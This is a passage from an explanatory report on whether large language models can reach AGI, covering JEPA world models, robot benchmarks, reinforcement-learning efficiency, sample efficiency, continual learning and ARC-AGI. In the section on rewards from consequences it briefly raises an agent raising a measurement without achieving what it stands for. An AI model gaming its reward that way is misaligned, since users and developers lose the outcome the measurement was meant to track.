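AMI Labs defends that further claim in its launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026). Much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, but a generative model has to predict it anyway. Suppose a pixel showing a leaf is equally likely to be light (1) or dark (0) in the next frame of a video. A network trained to minimize the squared error on that pixel does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs. It could instead learn the whole range of possible frames, but it would then use much of its capacity to model leaves.

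LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a vector that a network computes to represent an input, and a JEPA predicts the embedding of the next image instead of the image. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets out a simple version for robots. An encoder E turns the current observation oₜ into an embedding. A predictor P takes this embedding and the robot's action aₜ, and computes a guess at the next embedding:

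êₜ₊₁ = P(E(oₜ), aₜ)

The robot then acts, the encoder processes what the camera really sees, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the distance between the guess and the result:

loss = ‖êₜ₊₁ − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term never requires the system to rebuild the picture, so the encoder can drop the brightness of the leaf, but it can also drop everything else. If the encoder gives the same vector for every image, the predictor is always right and the first term is zero. This failure is known as representation collapse, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes the resulting representations as useless.

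The second term is meant to prevent this collapse. In several recent systems, R is a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread that is equally wide in every direction. Identical vectors have no spread, so they incur a large penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Another solution is to train the encoder first and then freeze it, so that it cannot collapse while the predictor trains. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) did this for a family of robot models in *RoboJEPA*.

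To plan, the software encodes a picture of the desired outcome and searches for the H actions whose predicted result comes closest to it:

choose aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁ to minimize ‖êₜ₊H − E(goal)‖

Zholus and colleagues choose the robot's actions with the cross-entropy method. It samples many sequences of actions, runs each through the predictor, keeps the best, samples new sequences close to those, and repeats. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes another picture and plans again. It doesn't need separate training for each task, because a new task only requires a new goal picture.

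Working with embeddings makes this search much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot version of Meta's V-JEPA 2, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels. This is a large practical advantage, but it does not show that a generative model cannot learn how the world works.

Errors can compound in JEPA too. To predict several steps ahead, the predictor takes its own earlier predictions as input, much as an LLM does with its own tokens. Zholus and colleagues found that larger models reliably did better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle only after training on longer runs of their own predictions.

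### What the robots can do

V-JEPA 2 first learned from video, and the robot version then learned how actions change a scene. A robot that used it could move objects it had never seen. But with a single level of planning, the model works best when each step can bring the robot closer to its goal, as in reaching for a cup. Picking up the cup and putting it elsewhere is harder, because the arm may first have to move away from its final position.

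*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) dealt with this by adding a second, coarser level of planning. Its models were trained on about 130 hours of unlabeled robot recordings. Given one picture of the finished scene, a real Franka arm picked up and placed a cup 70% of the time and a box 60% of the time, with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Single-level planners failed at such tasks.

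To study scale, Zholus and colleagues, most of them at Meta's research lab FAIR, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 collections of recordings from 12 kinds of robot. As with LLMs, prediction error fell smoothly with computing power, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the larger ones well. In simulation, abilities appeared in a plausible order. Moving the arm to a position took about 10²⁰ training operations, moving it while holding something took three times as many, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²².

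The team also ran the models on a real robot arm, alongside two controllers that the company Physical Intelligence built from pretrained vision-language models.

| Controller | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Words | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Words | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

JEPA did better on two tasks and worse on the third, the hardest. Zholus and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the systems differed in training and in how they received their goals. For example, π0.5 scored zero on lifting objects, though it can evidently lift them, since it picked up and placed objects half the time. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. RoboJEPA avoided this problem because its goal was a photograph, taken after someone had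 put the object and the arm in the right position. Nobody will do that for every household chore.

The comparison therefore gives little support to the wrong-route claim. It also doesn't test JEPA at the scale of a frontier LLM. The largest RoboJEPA training run used about 9.5 × 10²² operations, roughly a sixth of what Chinchilla needed in 2022 on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. But more computing power alone may not improve this version much, since its fitted curves suggest that it is already close to the lowest error it can reach with its present data and training.

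AMI Labs' most notable recent result is also about planning at several levels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, stacks up to four JEPAs. Each has its own embeddings and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level finds a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down. This repeats until the lowest level chooses the movements.

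In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, and planning took less computation. Using separate embeddings for each level helped, and so did breaking the route into stages. A hierarchy that used the same embeddings throughout scored a little over half as high as the three-level version. A planner that used the higher embeddings to judge progress, but did not break up the route, succeeded about 22% of the time.

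The higher levels kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs, although nobody had specified which mattered. They dropped whatever they could not predict far ahead, as LeCun's theory suggests they would, but unpredictable things can be important. In another simulation, a moving dot that sometimes jumped at random faded from the higher levels. That was harmless because the dot was only a distraction. If the dot had been a child near a road, a planner would have needed to track it using the lower levels.

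The gains were also uneven. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, planning with three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues tested plans using recordings from real robots but did not run those plans on a robot. They compared H-JEPA with other JEPA planners but not with any LLM-based system, so the result is only weak evidence about which approach is ahead.

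### World models inside language models

The second step in LeCun's argument is that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. But a model trained only on sequences might build a world model if having one improved its predictions. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, describes two experiments on small transformers that give different impressions of how well this works.

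In 2022, researchers trained an early GPT-style model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its internal activity came to represent the state of the board, and it used this representation to play. So a network can recover a hidden situation from a sequence of symbols when the symbols contain enough information to determine it. Anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from a list of Othello moves, but written descriptions of the physical world rarely contain enough information to determine the situation they describe.

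In the later experiment, transformers trained on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the map implied by their behaviour contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. A transformer can therefore predict very well without a coherent model of the world its data describes. The fault could stay hidden during ordinary requests and appear when a closed street forces a detour.

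Neither system was a general-purpose LLM, and neither learned about physical objects. The New York result is a good reason not to infer that a model has a sound world model because its answers are accurate. It is weaker evidence that a larger model trained on more varied data, or one trained to recover from detours, would have the same fault.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, tested LLMs on a game whose rules they wrote entirely in ordinary language. They also turned the rules into a simulator and trained other agents in it by reinforcement learning. Those agents could see the exact state of the game and won about 79% of the time. The LLMs, which had only the text, won 11%. They made illegal moves and lost track of the position.

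The LLMs did poorly, but this does not support the idea that text lacks the necessary information, because the simulator came from the text. The winning agents also had the advantage of practising in the game and receiving its state in a convenient form. A fairer test of the model's ability would let an LLM-based system write its own simulator and practise with it.

Alaswad and colleagues also argue more generally that because LLMs learn from text that other people wrote, they may learn which things occur together but miss what happens when someone acts. Someone who only reads weather diaries will notice that umbrellas and rain go together, but may not be able to tell whether opening an umbrella causes rain. In the usual notation, the diaries give P(rain | umbrella), while someone who acts needs P(rain | do(umbrella)), the chance of rain if she opens the umbrella herself.

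A world model trained on passive observation has the same problem, as the paper concedes. Watching video is passive, which is why V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of robot actions before it could plan. An LLM in reinforcement learning does act. It changes a program, runs the tests and learns from the results. Either kind of system can be trained on actions and their results, which is what matters here.

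### Why a capable agent must have a world model

A theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues published in 2025 supports the first step of LeCun's argument. The theorem is roughly that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough variety of goals, including ones that take many steps, must contain a predictive model of its environment. The more reliable the agent is and the more steps its goals take, the more accurate the model has to be.

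For example, suppose pressing a button sometimes turns on a light, and an agent has to press it ten times. Before it starts, it chooses whether to aim for the light coming on at least seven times or at most six. To have the better chance of succeeding, it should choose the first goal if the light comes on in more than about 65% of presses, and the second otherwise. An observer can therefore tell from its choice whether it takes the probability to be above or below 65%. By moving the cut-off and increasing the number of presses, the observer can work out the probability more precisely without looking inside the agent. If the agent chooses well for every button and every situation, its choices contain a complete model of how the environment responds.

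The theorem covers idealized agents that can see the full state of their surroundings and are competent at varied goals. The model need not be a picture or a separate module. The theorem is consistent with the New York result because the transformers there learned to do one thing well, which a system can often do without understanding much else.

LeCun's supporters can use this theorem to argue that AGI needs a world model, but not that it needs something other than an LLM, because the proof does not depend on how the agent works or how it learned. If an LLM-based agent became competent at enough long and varied goals, the theorem would imply that it had a world model too. If LLMs cannot acquire a world model, they will never be that competent. Other evidence is needed to determine whether they can acquire one.

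The environment doesn't have to be physical either. An agent that is reliable at software engineering needs an accurate model of programs, files and the people who use them, but it could be very bad at predicting how a towel will fold. Whether AGI needs to make this kind of physical prediction depends on whether its definition includes physical work. Even if the definition excludes physical work, AGI would still need physical knowledge for desk work that depends on it, such as an engineer's or a surgeon's planning.

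### Robots that run on language models

If text and generative training taught models nothing useful about the physical world, a robot should gain little from being built on a language model. Engineers can test this by letting an LLM direct a robot through code or by turning a vision-language model into a controller.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tried the first in November 2026. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that nine LLMs wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release less than three months earlier, scored 46.1.

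All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the persistent problem. The only successful way to move a box onto a shelf was to squeeze it between the robot's palms. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

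The pattern fits LeCun's remark about the cat fairly well, since the models could find their way around but couldn't handle objects. But poor handling can have several causes. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment, in which Astra directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with its original controls, and in all ten with controls that let it vary the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. At least part of the failure had therefore come from how the model was connected to the arm.

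Controllers built from vision-language models avoid some of this, because they produce movements directly. Ralls's *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions* describes a comparison that a team at Seoul National University ran on four tasks with a real robot arm. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had an average success rate of 76.9%, and the team's own model, Dynin-Robotics, 78.4%. Those scores come from one arm in one room, with tuning for each task, so they do not show that either model could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

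Dynin-Robotics' design is more interesting than its narrow lead. It treats words, images and movements as tokens in one sequence, as an LLM might, and also predicts what the camera will see next and what the finished scene should look like. In simulation, predicting the next scene and using the goal picture to guide the robot's movements helped only when combined. Either one alone did worse than ignoring the pictures. The model is generative and also has a kind of world model, so the choice between generative models and world models is less sharp than LeCun's four steps suggest.

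Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) is further evidence against LeCun's fourth step. It is a robot controller derived from a model pretrained mainly on video, with images and sound. The company claims the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a public leaderboard for robot control. The company is reporting on its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, the model has learned something useful about how things move from generative training on continuous, noisy data. LeCun could still be right that JEPA would learn the same things more efficiently.

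Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language model works with a separate world model that predicts the results of actions. To get a real robot to put a can in a basket, the team adapted the world model using only ten recorded attempts, all of which had failed. A system like this would support LeCun's view that planning needs a world model, but it keeps the language model he wants to replace.

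## Can LLMs learn from experience and from few examples?

A new employee often needs only a few corrections to improve at a task, and still remembers them a month later. Critics say LLMs fall short in both sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data, and continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience once the system is in use.

A system can be sample-efficient without learning continually, and vice versa. A model that learns a new card game from two examples in its prompt, then loses the rules when the conversation ends, is sample-efficient in that case but does not learn continually. A model that its developers update every night learns continually, though it may need ten thousand examples of each lesson. More training data can make up for poor sample efficiency, but it cannot replace continual learning, because data collected before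 release cannot show what a client will ask for next year.

### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (RL), thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point. In pretraining, a model sees what a person did in a situation, but never what would follow from its own actions. Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that a system can keep learning during ordinary use only if it can tell whether it did the right thing, which requires a goal. He does not count next-token prediction as a goal, because the prediction does not affect the token that arrives. He also denies that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge, since he thinks prior knowledge should be a first guess that experience can check.

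Patel objected that a model can predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton replied that an unexpected answer from the user would not change the model. Its weights would indeed stay the same, but, as Patel pointed out, a model can change its approach within a conversation.

Patel also asked why developers could not supply the missing goal through RL, which had helped models reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model has the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics mostly involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the world must be learned. His argument about goals therefore applies to LLMs in the narrow sense, but much less to a system that writes a program, runs it and receives a reward if the program works.

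Sutton also argues from history. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that general methods that make better use of computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to outperform LLMs in the same way. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be a mistake, but that in practice it has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers become attached to that approach.

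*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is less hostile to LLMs. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience. But they say that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for this, and they count adapting to feedback within a prompt as a form of learning. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people, and RL then generated 100 million more. This thousand-to-one ratio supports their view that experience will dwarf human data. But AlphaProof succeeded after starting from human knowledge, which counts against Sutton's claim that building on human knowledge always turns out badly.

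Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. If experts judge an answer before anyone acts on it, the model cannot discover strategies that the experts undervalue. To improve a user's fitness, for example, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward, then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. However, an agent can raise a measurement without achieving what it stands for, as a pupil can raise an exam mark by memorizing answers. User feedback helps correct this only if the user notices the problem.

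Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, and said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if he is right, imitation may be what matters most for AGI, because most definitions of AGI concern things that people can do and squirrels can't.

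### How much one attempt can teach

Both Sutton's proposal and the developers' current methods depend on rewards, and a reward may carry very little information. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares learning from rewards with learning from correct answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p. If training then shows it the right answer, it receives −log₂ p bits of information. If training shows it only whether it passed, it receives on average at most

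H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Bits from seeing the right answer | Most bits, on average, from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A model with a 1% chance of success nearly always fails, so another failure tells it almost nothing.

The gap widens as attempts get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a token of pretraining text provides at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. An attempt that takes 10,000 tokens and yields 0.08 bits provides 0.000008 bits per token, about 370,000 times less than 3. This ratio overstates pretraining's advantage, because most of the 3 bits are randomness that no model could predict. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, only about 0.23 bits of Chinchilla's loss per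 token are above the level set by this randomness. Using 0.23 instead of 3 lowers the ratio to about 28,000.

Each token of an RL attempt also takes more hardware time than a token of existing text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a model can process the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate an attempt one token at a time, which uses the hardware much less efficiently. An attempt can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

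Low success rates also make training erratic. With a 1% chance of success, 53% of batches of 64 attempts contain no successes. The other batches usually contain one or two, and training then pushes the model sharply towards whatever the successful attempts happened to do.

This explains why developers start with a pretrained model. A network choosing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it would never earn a reward. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for the model to learn from rewards, which is a good reply to Sutton's claim that imitation provides no useful starting point. The bits a model learns from RL may also be more useful than those from pretraining because, as Patel notes, they concern the task itself, whereas much of what the model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to it.

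Developers can get more from each attempt by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. In a game, a program can play against a copy of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near 50%. Another method is to train a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each step, training can use the change in that estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimate before the step, V(s′) is the estimate after it, and r is any reward received during the step. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Patel asked Sutton about a founder who hopes to sell a company in ten years, and Sutton replied that any progress raises her expectation of success, and that this increase rewards the steps that led to it. If winning the first customer raises her estimated chance of success from 10% to 15%, δ is about 0.05, and she can learn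 from that step years before the sale.

Good value functions for LLMs are difficult to train, because a promising line of reasoning may fail and a bad one may lead to a useful correction. Ilya Sutskever nevertheless told Patel in November 2025 that he expected value functions to work. He thought they would make RL faster, but that RL could eventually achieve the same results without them.

The limit H(p) applies only to the pass-or-fail result. A failed program also produces an error message, and the founder of a failed business learns about customers, suppliers and her own mistakes. Sutton similarly argues that animals learn from everything they sense as well as from rewards. An LLM can use an error message while the message is in its prompt. But if training uses only the final reward, very little of the information in the message reaches the model's weights.

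### Whether RL adds abilities

If RL can reinforce only what a model already does now and then, it may not give the model new abilities. Yue and colleagues, a team centred on Tsinghua University, tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. With a chance p of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. RL seemed to have made some good solutions much more frequent and others rarer.

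Patel thinks this is what we should expect given the information limit. If the pretrained model almost never solves a problem, RL has almost nothing to learn from. But with many attempts, a model is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. So a correct final answer shows that the pretrained model had the ability only if the working is also sound.

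RL can in practice give a model a new ability even if it only makes the model more reliable at steps it could already take. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a pretrained model that gets each one right half the time will complete it about once in a million attempts. RL could make each step reliable enough for the model to usually succeed.

RL can improve a model only so far if it never finds steps that the pretrained model would not take. Whether it can find them probably depends on the task and how long training lasts. Patel offers AlphaGo's "Move 37", an original strategy that RL discovered, as a counterexample. AlphaGo had self-play and, for its time, a great deal of computing power. In other kinds of work, developers would need a series of problems in which learning to solve each one let the model solve the next often enough to learn from it.

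### Learning from few examples

LLMs need far more language than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. Chinchilla's training set was nearly 5,000 times as large.

A bigger network would not close this gap. By the Chinchilla formula, a network of unlimited size would still need a little under a quarter of Chinchilla's text to match its loss using the 2022 values, or about a seventh using the refitted values. Better algorithms might do more, but in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel doubts that the sample efficiency of training has improved much in recent years. He attributes most of the progress to more and better data.

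LLMs train on far more words than a person encounters, but people also learn from what they see. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received about as many bytes through the eyes as all public text contains. LLMs may therefore not be wasteful with data by comparison, once all of a person's input is counted. But years of seeing everyday objects do not obviously explain why a student needs so few examples to learn calculus.

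Sutskever thinks people learn better than models do. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because doing that well after so little practice suggests an ability that will carry over to other work.

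In *Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Patel, Amodei agreed that the difference in sample efficiency between models and people was real but guessed that it wouldn't matter. A model starts with random weights, whereas evolution has already given a baby's brain a great deal of structure. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. He suggests that learning from a prompt lies between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, comparing all the text in pretraining with one person's reading is unfair because it leaves out how evolution prepared that person to learn.

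Sutskever had already considered evolution as an explanation, and he accepts it for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already good. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. He infers that humans have a better general method of learning.

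The size of the human genome supports him to some extent. Its three billion or so letters, of four kinds, would fit in 750 megabytes, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like the contents of a training set. It could have passed on an efficient way to learn. But this doesn't refute Amodei, because pretraining might also produce an efficient learner, though using far more resources.

Researchers could test his analogy by inventing a subject with its own rules and teaching it to a pretrained model and to adults with no relevant expertise, using the same examples and corrections for both. If the model improved as quickly as the adults, the amount of pretraining it needed would be little evidence of how well it learns afterwards. If it needed hundreds of times as many examples, comparing pretraining to evolution would not explain the difference. The subject would have to be truly new,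 since a disguised version of something in the training data would test memory.

Needing many examples to learn might not prevent AGI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that developers can compensate with more data, practice environments and computing power. They can also train a model once and then use many copies, so a lesson that takes a million examples may still add little to the cost of each copy. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns from as few examples as the best people do.

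He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while frontier training runs would soon use about 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. He argues that if a machine could learn as efficiently as a person with the same computation per example, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. Any large improvement in sample efficiency would therefore be extremely important, even if AGI does not depend on it.

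### Learning on the job

In the June 2025 essay, Patel argued that workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and find small ways to work better. He had spent more than 100 hours making LLM tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors might also have started badly, but they learned what he and his audience liked.

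Patel compares using LLMs to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play well from reading them.

Patel acknowledged that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with an LLM, its suggestions became useful only after he had rewritten several paragraphs, and by the next session it had lost what it had learned. Summaries can carry some information forward, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes reversed an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

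The models he used are now old, and newer ones may do the same tasks well from the start. That would weaken his example but not the general argument. Sutton calls the underlying idea the "big world hypothesis": the world is too large to teach an agent everything in advance, so the agent has to learn about the particular people and circumstances it meets.

Amodei replied that long prompts already allow something like this. A programmer may need six months to understand a large collection of code, while a model can start work once the code is in its prompt. He said a million tokens can amount to days or weeks of human reading. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code records so much of what a worker needs to know. A video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys may not be written down anywhere.

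Longer prompts require a lot of memory, because the model stores a key and a value for every token in every layer. A model with 80 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for each key and 1,024 for each value, at two bytes per number, needs about 330 kilobytes per token. A worker who takes in 30,000 words a day accumulates about five million tokens in 125 working days, which would occupy 1.6 terabytes. Amodei considers this an engineering problem. He also suggests that models may get worse with long prompts partly because developers trained them on shorter ones. But a model that can store five million tokens may still fail to find the relevant ones or to learn a skill from repeated corrections.

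He also replied that continual learning may be unnecessary, because broad training could teach a model most skills before anyone puts it to work. He noted that few people complain that coding agents lack a year's experience at their company. In early 2026, he thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

Whether AGI needs continual learning depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system that stores no new memories cannot score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric test, whereas OpenAI's economic definition requires only that the work gets done. Amodei often supported his answer by saying that AI without continual learning could earn trillions of dollars, but it could do so without meeting either definition.

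His two replies imply different results, and an employer could test both. One copy of a model would do a job for six months, keeping its full history in a long prompt. A fresh copy would receive only the written instructions that a new employee gets. If the experienced copy did much better on new assignments, and had improved as fast as a human worker, long prompts would be a workable way to learn on the job. If both copies did the work as well as the experienced human, the job would not need continual learning. If both fell well behind the human, Patel would be right about that job.

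Sutskever agrees with Patel that continual learning is important and would make it part of the goal. He imagines a system like a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little about any profession but can learn all of them. The system would keep learning once deployed, much as Silver and Sutton propose.

### Ways to make learning last

The simplest remedy is to store information outside the model. Software saves notes, documents or past conversations, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. The model can use a fact after seeing it once, and users can inspect or delete what the system has stored. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much such software can help during a task, but they don't measure whether a system improves from one month to the next.

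In *Position*, Park (2026) argues that AGI needs something like human explicit memory, which can record a single event and later reconstruct it from a small cue. He compares an LLM's weights to human implicit memory, which slowly acquires habits and skills through repetition. In people, explicit memory depends on the hippocampus, and Park believes that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning do too.

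The comparison fits training well, since one example barely changes a model's weights. It fits a complete LLM-based system less well, because a prompt or a saved note can record an event immediately. Evidence about the hippocampus shows how humans record events, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could do so differently. Park proposes adding explicit memory to LLMs rather than abandoning them.

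Notes are less suitable for skills that people can't easily describe, like playing the saxophone. A system may need to change its weights to learn these. In test-time training, the model takes a few training steps on new material while it is in use. Changing all the weights for every user would be expensive, so developers can freeze the original network and train a small addition. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, they can represent the change as the product of two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. This reduces the number of adjustable values from 67 million to about 262,000.

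In nested learning, different parts of the network update at different rates. Fast parts adapt to the current task, while slower parts retain for longer what proves useful. In self-editing, the model turns new material into its own training examples and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning can reward the examples that improve later performance. However, if the model misunderstands the material, it will train on its own mistakes.

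Every method that changes the weights can damage what the model already knows. Sutton calls this catastrophic interference and considers it evidence that deep learning generalizes badly. A model that learns one client's unusual accounting rules might start applying them to every client. A higher score immediately after an update shows only that the update had an effect. To test a method properly, researchers have to clear the prompt, wait until the model has learned other things, and then check both the new skill and the old ones.

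Frequent retraining is the least elegant option and perhaps the easiest to adopt. Another commenter on Patel's 2025 essay, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described developers adding a round of training every week, and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work. He gave a 50% chance of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028. Copies of a model could combine what they learned in thousands of jobs, which human workers can't do. But customers may refuse to share confidential data, and someone still has to judge which of the model's actions were good.

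Greenblatt doubts that this kind of training differs fundamentally from human learning. He thinks people mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which is close to RL. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he considers these differences of degree. If he is right, continual learning could improve gradually as developers reduce these weaknesses. Another post for the Dwarkesh Podcast also predicts gradual progress, with early versions soon and human-level continual learning in perhaps another five to ten years.

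| Method | Where the system keeps new lessons | Still an LLM-based system? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompts | In the prompt, until someone clears it | Yes |
| External memory | In files that software can search | Yes |
| Test-time training | In the weights or a small addition to them | Yes |
| Nested learning | In parts of the network that change at different speeds | Yes, if language pretraining supplies the core |
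| Self-editing | In the weights, through examples the model writes | Yes |
| Frequent retraining | In the next version's weights | Yes |
| Learning from experience alone | In a network without language pretraining | No |

Only the last method would replace LLMs. Silver is pursuing it at his new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the laboratory aims to build a system with no pretraining. If any of the other methods let an LLM learn lasting skills from a few corrections, Sutton would be right that AGI needs to learn from experience, but wrong that an LLM is a bad place to start.

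## Can LLMs solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

People can often handle an unfamiliar problem by learning from a few examples. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure this ability, and he predicted that LLMs would not solve them just by getting bigger. LLMs' results on the puzzles therefore test a sceptic's prediction.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet uses "skill" for performance at familiar tasks and "intelligence" for dealing with unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. A developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough examples or writing the rules into the program, so a skilful system may still fail when the task changes.

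His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, expresses the idea as a formula. In simplified form, it is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (value × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Value is how much it matters to reach a given level of skill at the task. The other three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution missing from the simplest explanation of the training examples.

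Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. A system that needed experience of 0.2 scores 2, while one that needed 0.9 scores 0.6. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, because no general method can find the shortest program. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. It uses new puzzles that require very little prior knowledge and gives the solver only a few examples of each.

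### A puzzle in words

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid.

In an invented example, the first grid contains a grey ring three cells wide with an empty centre, a solid grey bar, and a single red cell in a corner. In the second grid of the pair, the centre of the ring is red, the bar is unchanged, and the red cell in the corner is gone. The second pair starts with two such rings, a grey L-shape and a single blue cell, and ends with both centres blue and the single cell gone. The test grid has a ring four cells wide with an empty two-by-two centre, and a single green cell.

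One rule that fits both examples and also works on the test is to fill whatever a grey shape encloses with the colour of the lone cell, then remove that cell. In the test, this turns four cells green. Colouring the middle cell of each ring also fits the examples, but the larger ring in the test has no middle cell. The solver has to get every cell of the grid right. The puzzle requires an understanding of objects, colours and enclosure, which young children have, but no specialist knowledge.

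### The prediction and the arrival of o3

In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet described an LLM as a large store of patterns that can interpolate between its training examples. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could handle the shifts that were common in their training data but failed on others, although the method is the same. He thought larger models would acquire more skills, and might automate many jobs in stable conditions, without learning to handle truly new situations. He expected progress to come from combining deep learning with a search through possible programs.

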